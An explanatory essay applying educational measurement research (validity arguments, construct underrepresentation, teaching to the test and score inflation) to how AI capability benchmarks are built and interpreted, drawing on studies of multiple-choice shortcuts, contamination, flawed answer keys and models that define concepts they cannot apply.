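# What educational research on authentic and formative assessment implies for AI capability evaluations

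## What is a test score supposed to tell us?

Educational measurement is the study of how to infer what people know and can do from their performance on tests. This is difficult because a test covers only a small sample of what a student could be asked to do. A teacher sees twenty answers from one morning and has to judge how well the student knows algebra. People who test AI models have the same problem, because they give a model a few hundred tasks and want to know how it will handle others. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) points out that developers rely on the results to track progress and regulators rely on them to judge risk. The European Union's AI Act also builds benchmarks into several of its provisions. Education researchers have spent decades studying how to draw conclusions from test performance and have documented many ways it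 can go wrong.

A test score reflects a sample of a test-taker's performance, but people usually want to know about an ability that no one can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. Researchers call this ability the construct. Competence means what a test-taker can do across a whole domain, as opposed to its performance on the tasks it was given. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates the distinction with a maze-solving program. "It solved 80% of the mazes in the test" describes performance, and is weak evidence of competence unless we also know how hard the mazes were. "It reliably solves mazes up to this size" describes competence, and would stay true if the tester swapped the easy mazes for hard ones. Statements about competence are harder to establish but more useful, because the point of testing is to predict. Universities, for example, use admission tests because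 they expect the scores to predict how applicants will do once admitted.

Educational researchers judge test scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a score would be across similar tasks, graders or occasions. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the score. If a student gets nearly the same mark on a spelling test every week, the mark is reliable, but it is poor evidence that the student can write an essay.

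What a score should tell us also depends on the purpose of the test. Formative assessment guides later teaching or learning, as when a teacher gives a quiz on fractions to decide what to reteach the next day. Summative assessment, such as a final examination, is used to certify students, rank them or make decisions about them. AI developers do both when they test a half-trained model to see what to fix and a finished one to announce what it can do.

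### How an AI benchmark works

An evaluation is any procedure that tests what an AI model can do and reports a result. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the format to the late 1980s and to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. After years of grand promises from AI researchers, the agency wanted to know whether they had made any progress. It began setting concrete problems with public data for building systems, and scoring the systems on data it had held back.

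A test run on a present-day language model goes roughly as follows. The tester picks the tasks and decides whether the model will choose among given options or produce its own answer. A template turns each task into a prompt, often with instructions and sometimes with worked examples. The tester also fixes the model version, the tools the model may use, the amount of text it may generate, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random its output is. After the model responds, a program compares the response with a stored answer or runs some other automatic check, or a person or a second AI model judges it against written criteria. Finally, the tester averages the scores across the tasks.

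Freiesleben and Zezulka write that average, for a model $f$ and a set $D_e$ of tasks $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, as the empirical error

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on a single task, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The familiar percentage correct is then $1-\hat{R}(f)$. What users of the benchmark want is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over all the tasks that could have come from the same source. Getting from the first quantity to the second is safe under three conditions. The model must be independent of the test tasks, so it must not have trained on them. The tasks must be independent draws from a single distribution. And there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, at the price of a wider margin of error.

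Freiesleben (2026) observes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that school tests have the same parts as benchmarks, namely items, a rule for counting errors, test-takers, and an average. Psychologists have a developed theory of what must be true before anyone can interpret the average as an ability, while benchmark builders have mostly stopped at the three statistical conditions.

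### Four steps from answers to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane made that theory practical by treating the use of a test score as an argument in steps, each of which needs its own evidence. In *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who train health professionals, Cook and Hatala (2016) explain the steps as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

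Two invented cases illustrate the steps. A school uses a twenty-question mathematics exam to decide who may enter an advanced course. A software company gives a model 500 bug reports from public projects, lets it edit the code, and counts a bug as fixed when the project's automatic tests pass. The company wants to know whether the model can repair the company's own software without a human checking the result.

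Scoring turns what the test-taker did into a number. Suppose the exam includes a question from a Californian testing programme, reprinted in Linn, Baker and Dunbar's *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment*. Half of the students at James's school get into the nearby public university and half into the private college. James adds the halves, gets 100%, and concludes that one of the two will accept him. Students must explain why he may be wrong. A grader who gives credit for a tidy diagram could pass a student who never noticed that some people get into both. In the coding case, the project's tests might miss the damage that a careless repair does elsewhere, or reject a sound one because it uses a different function name. Real benchmarks have such quirks. In the ImageNet contest for image recognition, a program had five guesses per picture and succeeded if one of them matched the label. Freiesleben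 and Zezulka note that for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would score perfectly. Guessing two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would count as an error, even if the picture showed a dog sitting in a street.

Generalization means treating the score on these tasks as an estimate of the score on all tasks of the same kind. The student might have received a different mark on twenty other questions. Generalizability theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate how much of a score depends on which tasks and graders happened to be chosen. If the 500 bugs given to the model were an independent random sample, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. But bugs from the same project resemble one another, so 500 of them provide less information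 than 500 unrelated bugs. The published repairs may also have been in the model's training data (contamination), in which case the score doesn't show how well the model fixes bugs it hasn't been trained on.

Even a sound estimate of test performance may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The step from one to the other is called extrapolation. The exam consists of short, well-posed problems, but the advanced course may require a week's struggle with a single hard one. The company's own code may lack the clear descriptions and ready-made tests that come with the public bug reports. Cook and Hatala list evidence that would support extrapolation, such as a correlation between test scores and performance in the real setting, or a check that experts outscore novices.

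The decision can be wrong even if everything before it is sound. The school may have set its pass mark too high or too low, or may be turning away the students who would have gained most from the course. For the company, a model that repairs nine bugs in ten is a great help if an engineer reviews its work, but a liability if it has sole charge of a payment system, because its failed repairs then reach customers.

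Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to prevent crossing. More evidence for a strong step does not strengthen a weak one, so it makes sense to start by examining the step that seems weakest.

AI researchers have begun to use the scheme. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale for 782 models to measure how fast the price of a given level of capability is falling, and then audited the scale step by step. The scale uses ten "anchor" benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of them, and six behaved differently for models from different years, so the scoring step failed. Contamination, which Zhu counts as a scoring fault, would produce that pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. The generalization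 step remained open because the data were too sparse to show whether capability is one thing or several. The extrapolation step passed because the scale agreed with people's preferences between models and with another capability index, though Zhu gives this little weight because almost any competent measure would have passed. The decision step also passed. Zhu had expected the scale to be least precise for the strongest models, but it was most precise for them because testers run them on more benchmarks.

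### Two ways for a score to mislead

Kane's steps show where a fault lies, and an older distinction from the psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, classifies it. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may depend on something unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). Messick holds that every assessment has both faults to some degree. The invented coding benchmark underrepresents software engineering because none of its tasks require the model to decide what to build.

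Irrelevant influences can raise or lower a score. A science test written in difficult prose understates what poor readers know about science. Burden gives the more extreme example of a dog that scores nothing on a written intelligence test because it cannot read. Similarly, a model can solve a problem but lose the mark for putting the answer in the wrong format. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when the wording of a question gives a clue or some pupils already know a reading passage. Messick also mentions a musician whose sight-reading piece is one they have practised for months, and the obvious counterpart for models is contamination.

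What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people argue about it. Skill at explaining mathematics is a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in the score if the test measures what the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics called mathematical power, which includes communicating ideas. Similarly, the readability of a code repair hardly matters if the construct is producing programs that run, but it matters a great deal if the construct is working on a project with other people.

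### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Messick thought that validity describes the meaning people attach to test scores and the actions they take based on that meaning, not the test itself. According to Cook and Hatala, the field adopted his framework as its standard in 1999 and again in 2014. Those are the years of the two latest editions of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guidelines of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME).

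Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because levels are often high when there is no cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. The same laboratory test remains useful for monitoring patients after cancer treatment.

Zhu's capability scale shows the same split. Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998). The estimated yearly fall in prices changed much more, from 40–60% to about 30%, although the change was within the margin of error under the statistical treatment Zhu had chosen in advance. The scores were good evidence of which model is stronger, but much poorer evidence of how much stronger it is. Changing who takes a test can matter as much as changing how its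 scores are used. Freiesleben points out that a reasoning test backed by decades of evidence from humans may measure only memory in a language model whose training text included the questions.

Not everyone accepts this broad idea of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what people take it to mean and whether they should use it in a particular way. Freiesleben objects that Kane's approach gives plenty of guidance on what people may conclude from a score but very little on what the construct is. For a construct like reasoning, Freiesleben would start from a "nomological network", which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. Researchers first set out how reasoning should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities such as working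 memory, and then check whether benchmark scores correlate in that way.

The complaint is valid for a construct as vague as "reasoning", but much less so for whether a model can fix a given company's bugs, because the company can more or less list what it wants done. Kane conceded that theoretical constructs usually need a network of this kind, so the two approaches are more compatible than the dispute suggests.

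### Lindquist's advice

When a test differs too much from what people care about, one remedy is to make the two more alike. The American test designer E. F. Lindquist recommended this in 1951, in a passage that Linn and colleagues quote. He wrote that a test question should call for "the same things, however complex" as the criterion situation, meaning the real performance that the test stands in for. A test of writing, for example, should have students write, not just answer questions about grammar. Authentic assessment, which uses tasks that resemble the valued performance, follows the same principle. Linn and colleagues add another reason to make tests resemble the goal. The wider the gap between an indicator and the goal behind it, the more likely it is that pressure to raise the indicator will distort the work. One result is score inflation, in which scores rise more than ability does.

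Lindquist said a test should resemble the real thing only as closely as efficiency, comparability, economy and expediency permit, which is often not very closely. A closer resemblance strengthens the extrapolation step but can weaken the two steps before it. Essays are harder to grade consistently than grammar questions, and a student could answer dozens of short questions in the hour it takes to write one essay.

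## When does a right answer show competence?

New York State's Regents exam in geometry included written proofs, which students couldn't get right by picking among options. The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld described a teacher who won recognition for superior teaching because his students did so well on the exam. As Linn and colleagues retell the case, he had his students memorize all twelve proofs that might appear on it.

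A correct proof is strong evidence of understanding if the theorem is new to the student, but almost none if the student has rehearsed the proof. A grader who reads only the finished proof cannot tell which is the case. Linn and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge how much thinking a task demands from the task alone, because that also depends on what the test-taker has practised. The problem is worse with AI models because few people outside a developer know what was in the training data.

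A student can get a right answer without the ability being tested, either by recalling the answer or by guessing. Suppose a student knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions on a four-option test and guesses blindly at the rest. The expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. But few guesses are blind. If the student can always eliminate two of the four options, half the guesses will be right on average, and a score of 70% corresponds to knowing only 40% of the answers. Students can also use shortcuts, which are features that go with right answers for reasons unrelated to the subject. For example, if the longest option is usually correct, a student can score well by always choosing it.

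### Right answers without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how well a model can score on multiple-choice tests using shortcuts alone. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items not used in training. Any accuracy above chance had to come from the way the options were written.

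| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU has about 14,000 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, which makes blind guessing harder, but a language model wrote the extra wrong options, and these turned out to be easier to tell from the right ones. Outside researchers found that choosing the "odd one out" among TruthfulQA's four options often gave the right answer, so the second version has only one wrong option per question. Chandak and colleagues' model still reached 83% on that version.

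These figures show what a model can achieve if someone trains it to exploit the options, so it would be a mistake to subtract them from a model's published score. Without that training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that also sees the question may not use the shortcut at all. Still, the experiment shows that a high score doesn't prove the model could have answered without the options.

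When a question has only two possible answers, a habit of giving one of them can look like knowledge. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a qualifying phrase or swapping in related but wrong words. The false definition of a hyperparameter, for example, left out that it concerns a neural network. They then asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether each definition was correct. Most of the models caught the false definitions with high accuracy, but they also rejected many of the true ones. These models would have scored well on a test made up entirely of false definitions, but a program that always answered "false" would have scored even higher.

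A high score can also reflect a narrower skill than the one people have in mind. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific advances that happened after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism behind an advance 79.2% of the time, when chance was 25%. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen at all 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. These are different questions, so the gap isn't purely an effect of format. Someone who saw only the first score could have concluded that the model was good at predicting scientific advances.

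### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues recommend a method they call answer matching. The model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, which is given the reference answer, then checks whether the two answers are equivalent. This is usually easier than judging whether an answer is right without a reference.

To compare scoring methods, they needed cases in which they could establish the truth independently. For problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, a program can check whether a written answer equals the correct one. They scored one model's answers to the hardest problems in several ways and compared each method with the program, using a statistic called Scott's $\pi$:

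$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Multiple choice reached only 0.26. In about 85% of its errors, multiple choice gave the model credit for problems the model could not solve when it had to produce the answer itself. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a 1.7-billion-parameter grader. DeepSeek-V3, roughly 400 times larger, reached 0.72 when it graded without the reference answer and 0.98 with it.

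Chandak and colleagues also tried a stricter kind of multiple choice, in which the model judges each option separately as true or false. The model's accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But this format's agreement with the program was only 0.43 because it gave credit for different problems, which shows that an average can look right even when many of the individual marks are wrong.

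The choice of method also changed how models ranked. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed. Several commercial chat models moved up the ranking, while some models with freely available weights dropped sharply. A company that wants a model to write answers for its customers could therefore choose the wrong one if it relied on a multiple-choice ranking.

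Answer matching works only for questions with a single right answer, and many multiple-choice questions don't make clear what sort of answer is wanted once the options are removed. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions as unsuitable, which skewed the rest towards science and mathematics. They also did not test whether the grader would wrongly accept vague answers or responses that gave several answers at once. Answer matching would not have caught the Regents teacher either, because a memorized answer matches the reference.

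### Reading the reasoning

Mathematics teachers ask students to show their working, partly to catch right answers that came from luck or errors that cancelled out. Evaluators can do the same with models that write out their reasoning. Ejaz and colleagues read the models' explanations as well as their verdicts, and found that most of the models looked for, and sometimes made up, reasons to reject correct definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 instead often pointed out a problem with a definition and then accepted it anyway. The verdicts alone would not have shown that it had identified the problem.

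A model can reason at greater length without reasoning more deeply. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) classified the steps models wrote while solving mathematics problems. MiniMax-M2 averaged 431 steps and got 94% of the problems right, compared with 139 steps and 87% for the older DeepSeek-R1. But when MiniMax-M2 reflected on its work, it mostly monitored its own progress and did little of the deeper analysis the researchers were looking for.

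Even flawless working may not show how the test-taker reached the answer. A student can copy a result from a neighbour and then write a neat derivation of it. Researchers call a model's written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies even with the language of the question. Students can also memorize the working along with the conclusion, as they did with the twelve Regents proofs, and only a theorem outside those twelve would have revealed it.

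### Exams written for people

Most students do not have the questions in advance, and a short exam works fairly well for them because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column will get 52 − 38 wrong, and a teacher who knows this mistake can detect it with a question or two. Benchmark builders often borrow exams that rely on this predictability, but it isn't obvious that models' errors are predictable in the same way.

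Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the problem formally. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be everything one could ask about a concept, such as whether each of a huge number of poems is a haiku. A person's understanding of the concept is a function $f$ that labels every item in $\mathcal{X}$ as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct labelling. In practice people hold only a limited set of labellings, $\mathcal{F}_h$. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time. A small set of questions $S$ is then enough to establish understanding if

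$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as the smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A keystone also tests a model's understanding if models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. Otherwise, a model could answer every question in the keystone correctly and still misunderstand the concept. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

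Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had already given reasons for suspicion in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*. They pointed out that reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire could change a model's answers substantially, while people's answers tend to stay the same. They also noted that more able people tend to think faster, whereas small models are usually faster than large ones without being more capable.

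To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether models that could correctly define a concept could also use it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they had to classify examples, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The failure rate was 40% for producing examples and 40% for editing them. For classification, it was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than a coin toss, so the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not rhyme.

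A second experiment needed no human graders. After a model answered an MMLU question correctly, it wrote five related questions and answers to them, then graded each answer in a separate query. Some of the answers were deliberately wrong, so that a model could not do well by approving everything. About 31% of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. However, the method counts a careless grading slip the same as a deep confusion, so it may be better evidence of inconsistency than of misunderstanding.

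*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that people memorize definitions too. The Regents students are evidence for this objection, since they could write out proofs that they may not have understood. Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that the twelve proofs were therefore never a keystone, but by the same reasoning neither is a definition. When the researchers added correctly classified examples to the keystone, the models that passed these longer tests did only modestly better on further examples.

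The post also halves all the paper's numbers, claiming that the paper inflated them by doubling them. Halving is right for classification but wrong for producing and editing examples, because the paper rescaled only the classification results. The post's best point is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people make them.

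*SimpleToM* (2024) compares people and models on a different ability, working out what others know and what they will do as a result. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone off. A model may correctly say that the shopper doesn't know the milk is bad, but then predict that the shopper will complain instead of paying. On a sample of 50 stories, people did well both at inferring what the characters knew and at predicting and judging their behaviour. GPT-5 excelled at the inferences, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it had to apply them.

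*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared several benchmarks of this kind and found that the gap varied widely. In the most extreme case, a Llama model recognized mental states 99.4% of the time but applied that knowledge correctly only 27.5% of the time. On another benchmark the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model was better at applying than at recognizing. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised one model's accuracy on a set of harder questions from 38.0% to 66.5%, so some of what looks like missing understanding is an ability the model has but does not use without help.

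For the same reason, wrong answers also call for caution. Few teachers would assume that a student's abilities are all-or-nothing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's failure on a task people find easy proves the ability is absent only under that assumption.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the failure rates they found are weak evidence about the best current models. The logical argument depends less on which models were tested. Anyone who tests models with a human exam needs some evidence that models which pass it can do what people who pass it can do. The simplest way to get that evidence is to test directly whether a model can use a concept, without assuming that it can because it can define the concept.

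Models may make predictable mistakes of their own. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts. They mentioned inner states less often than people do, and their answers correlated poorly with people's but well with one another's. If models also share misunderstandings, test designers could write questions to detect them, as teachers do for children.

### What benchmark builders offer as evidence

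In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers justify what their scores mean. They started from 46,114 papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark for language models. Of these, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Only 53% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. About a third compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing scores.

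These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it describes academic practice better than practice inside AI companies.

The reviewers found that 38% of benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing material, and they give the American mathematics competition AIME as an example of how this can go wrong. AIME does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers, which had long been a weakness of language models. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, a later article by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, recommends testing variations that make little difference to people but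 may cause a model to make mistakes, such as adding digits to a number or changing an irrelevant detail.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of "reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finding out how much each of these contributes requires comparing GSM8K scores with scores on other tests.

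### Agreement between tests

If two tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should do well on the other, and a strong correlation between their scores is called convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with tests of other abilities. If a new mathematics test's scores correlated at 0.8 with a reading test and at 0.4 with an established mathematics test, the new test would mostly be measuring reading.

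About 35% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject. Such comparisons can mislead, because 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and two tests that share questions will agree regardless of what they measure.

A more fundamental problem is that models differ enormously in size, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. In a study of children aged five to fifteen, reading scores would correlate with running speed because both improve with age, and a careless researcher might conclude that they reflect a single ability. Similarly, scores on a coding benchmark and a poetry benchmark can correlate strongly even if the two benchmarks measure different things.

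*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows how this undermines factor analysis, a standard technique that psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities. Wang and colleagues cite a study that applied the technique to 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, representing reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Kearns argues that the factors such studies extract are often little more than stand-ins for model size.

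Computer scientists have a rival technique that predicts scores on new tasks from a few summary numbers, which they extract from existing benchmark scores. But this technique ignores measurement error, so it treats every quirk of the existing benchmarks as if it were ability. Kearns combines the two approaches. In simplified form, the score $x_{ij}$ of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ depends on the model's abilities $\theta_i$, and these depend partly on its size $s_i$:

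$$\theta_i = g(s_i) + u_i, \qquad x_{ij} = \lambda_j^{\top}\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The term $u_i$ stands for whatever makes a model better or worse than expected for its size, $\lambda_j$ for how much benchmark $j$ draws on each ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for measurement error. Size still increases ability, but it is no longer treated as an ability itself. Kearns fitted the full version to results from a public leaderboard. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after adjusting for the complexity of each statistical model, and it predicted scores on held-out tasks better than the computer scientists' technique.

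Kearns hopes that combining many imperfect benchmarks will give a sound estimate of an ability, much as errors average out over repeated measurements of a table. This works if the benchmarks' errors are independent. But if all the mathematics benchmarks shared a flaw, for instance because they all used multiple choice or were all in the training data, they would agree on a wrong estimate.

### Three accounts of validity

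Whether agreement between tests is enough depends on what validity requires. The most demanding account is the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal one, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The Regents exam fails that standard for the class that memorized the proofs, because differences in how well students memorized, not in how well they understood geometry, would have determined their marks.

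Freiesleben thinks the standard is too demanding for language models because it's unclear what it would mean for "reasoning" to exist inside one. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Kane's step-by-step account and the nomological network that Freiesleben prefers both avoid the question of existence. Convergent and discriminant evidence are ways of checking the relations in such a network.

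Freiesleben suggests basing the network initially on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks such as continuing a number series at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may differ. But people will interpret the word "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend, and it is much easier to give a hundred extra tests to a model than to a person.

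The causal account is still useful because evaluators can ask about any high score whether it would have been lower if the model had lacked the ability.

### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong, or a question has no clear answer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K are invalid. In the set they analysed themselves, 88 of 997 questions (about 9%) were labelled invalid. Correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

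Such a jump is possible because strong models make few real mistakes on easy problems, so faulty questions can account for most of their apparent mistakes. If the answer key is wrong for 5 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 98% must have given at least three of the key's wrong answers, which suggests memorization more than mathematical skill.

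Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so Truong and colleagues use the pattern of right and wrong answers to find the suspicious ones. They begin with the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the test reveals about a model's ability, then the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly must follow what statisticians call the Rasch model,

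$$P(X_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the difficulty of the question. On every question, better models should then succeed more often. If weaker models tend to get a question right and stronger ones get it wrong, the fault may lie with the question. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the questions flagged in this way had evident flaws.

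The method can wrongly flag a sound question because it tests a different skill from the rest. It can also miss bad questions, and it gives no information about a question that every model answers the same way.

Questions that other models have checked may still not test what they are supposed to. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, had one language model write more than 2,000 questions based on American science standards, had three others check them, and discarded the 89 on which the checkers disagreed. A former science teacher then reviewed questions that had passed and found that some did not fit the standards they were meant to test.

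## What happened when schools taught to the test?

The Regents teacher prepared one class for twelve proofs. By the late 1980s, entire American school systems showed signs of raising their scores in much the same way. John Jacob Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, wondered why the state's students kept scoring above the national average on commercial tests when they did poorly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and found that elementary school students in every one also scored above the national average. Commentators called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

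Every state could be above the "national average" because that average came from a sample of students (the norm group) whom the publisher had tested years earlier. Students everywhere might have improved since then, or schools might have become better at producing high scores on those particular tests. To find out which it was, researchers needed an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody had prepared for.

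### A district takes its old test again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, ran such an audit in a large, poor urban district. People there regarded the official tests as high-stakes, meaning the results had important consequences. The researchers promised not to name the district. Another district had pulled out weeks before the testing because of the political risk.

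The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to a similar one. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores below are in grade equivalents, so 3.7 is typical of a student in the seventh month of third grade, which is when the district held its tests.

| Year and test | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|
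| 1986, old test | 4.25 |
| 1987, new test | 3.7 |
| 1990, new test | 4.3 |
| 1990, old test again | 3.83 |

The new test was unfamiliar, and its norms were seven years more recent and harder to beat, so the drop of about half a school year in 1987 does not mean that children had suddenly become worse at mathematics. Scores recovered within three years. If they had recovered because children got better at mathematics, the third-graders of 1990 should have done at least as well on the old test as those of 1986, but they scored about four months lower. After Koretz and colleagues adjusted for the age of the norms, the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

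Some schools had much larger gaps. One school scored three years and three months lower on the old test, and five of the 36 were at least a year lower. Only five did better on the old test, by about three months at most. The gap also appeared when the researchers compared the same students' scores on both tests. In mathematics, the median student was at the 67th percentile nationally on the current test but at the 51st on the old one.

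Low effort alone could have produced the gap, since the children had no reason to try hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the official test, with different questions but the same content and format, which didn't count either. The median mathematics score was 4.9 on the official test and 4.8 on the parallel form, so the children apparently tried about as hard when nothing was at stake. They had taken the official test a few weeks earlier, so practice could have made up for some lost effort, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly in mathematics, reading and vocabulary.

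The results on the parallel form also suggest that the teachers hadn't taught the exact questions on the official test. If they had, their students should have done worse on the parallel form, which had different questions. It seems that the students had learned to handle that type of test, and that this helped them much less on another type.

Another comparison used a test the researchers wrote themselves, which covered the same content as the official test but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Because these formats are harder, the researchers gave both tests in two other districts to work out how much lower the scores should be. Even after this adjustment, students scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the official test.

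The reading results were less consistent. The median school did about equally well on the old and current tests in 1990. But reading scores had fallen by eight months when the test changed in 1987 and had regained only one month by 1990, so there was less inflation to find.

### Kentucky and Texas

Many reformers hoped to solve the problem with better tests. In the 1990s, Kentucky built a testing programme, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), around its own standards for what students should learn. KIRIS scores rose quickly, but researchers found no similar rise in Kentucky's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students in each state. NAEP is a good check on gains like these because schools are neither rewarded nor punished for their results and so have little reason to prepare for it.

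In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked Kentucky's teachers why scores had gone up. The teachers credited test preparation and familiarity with the test much more than improved knowledge or skills.

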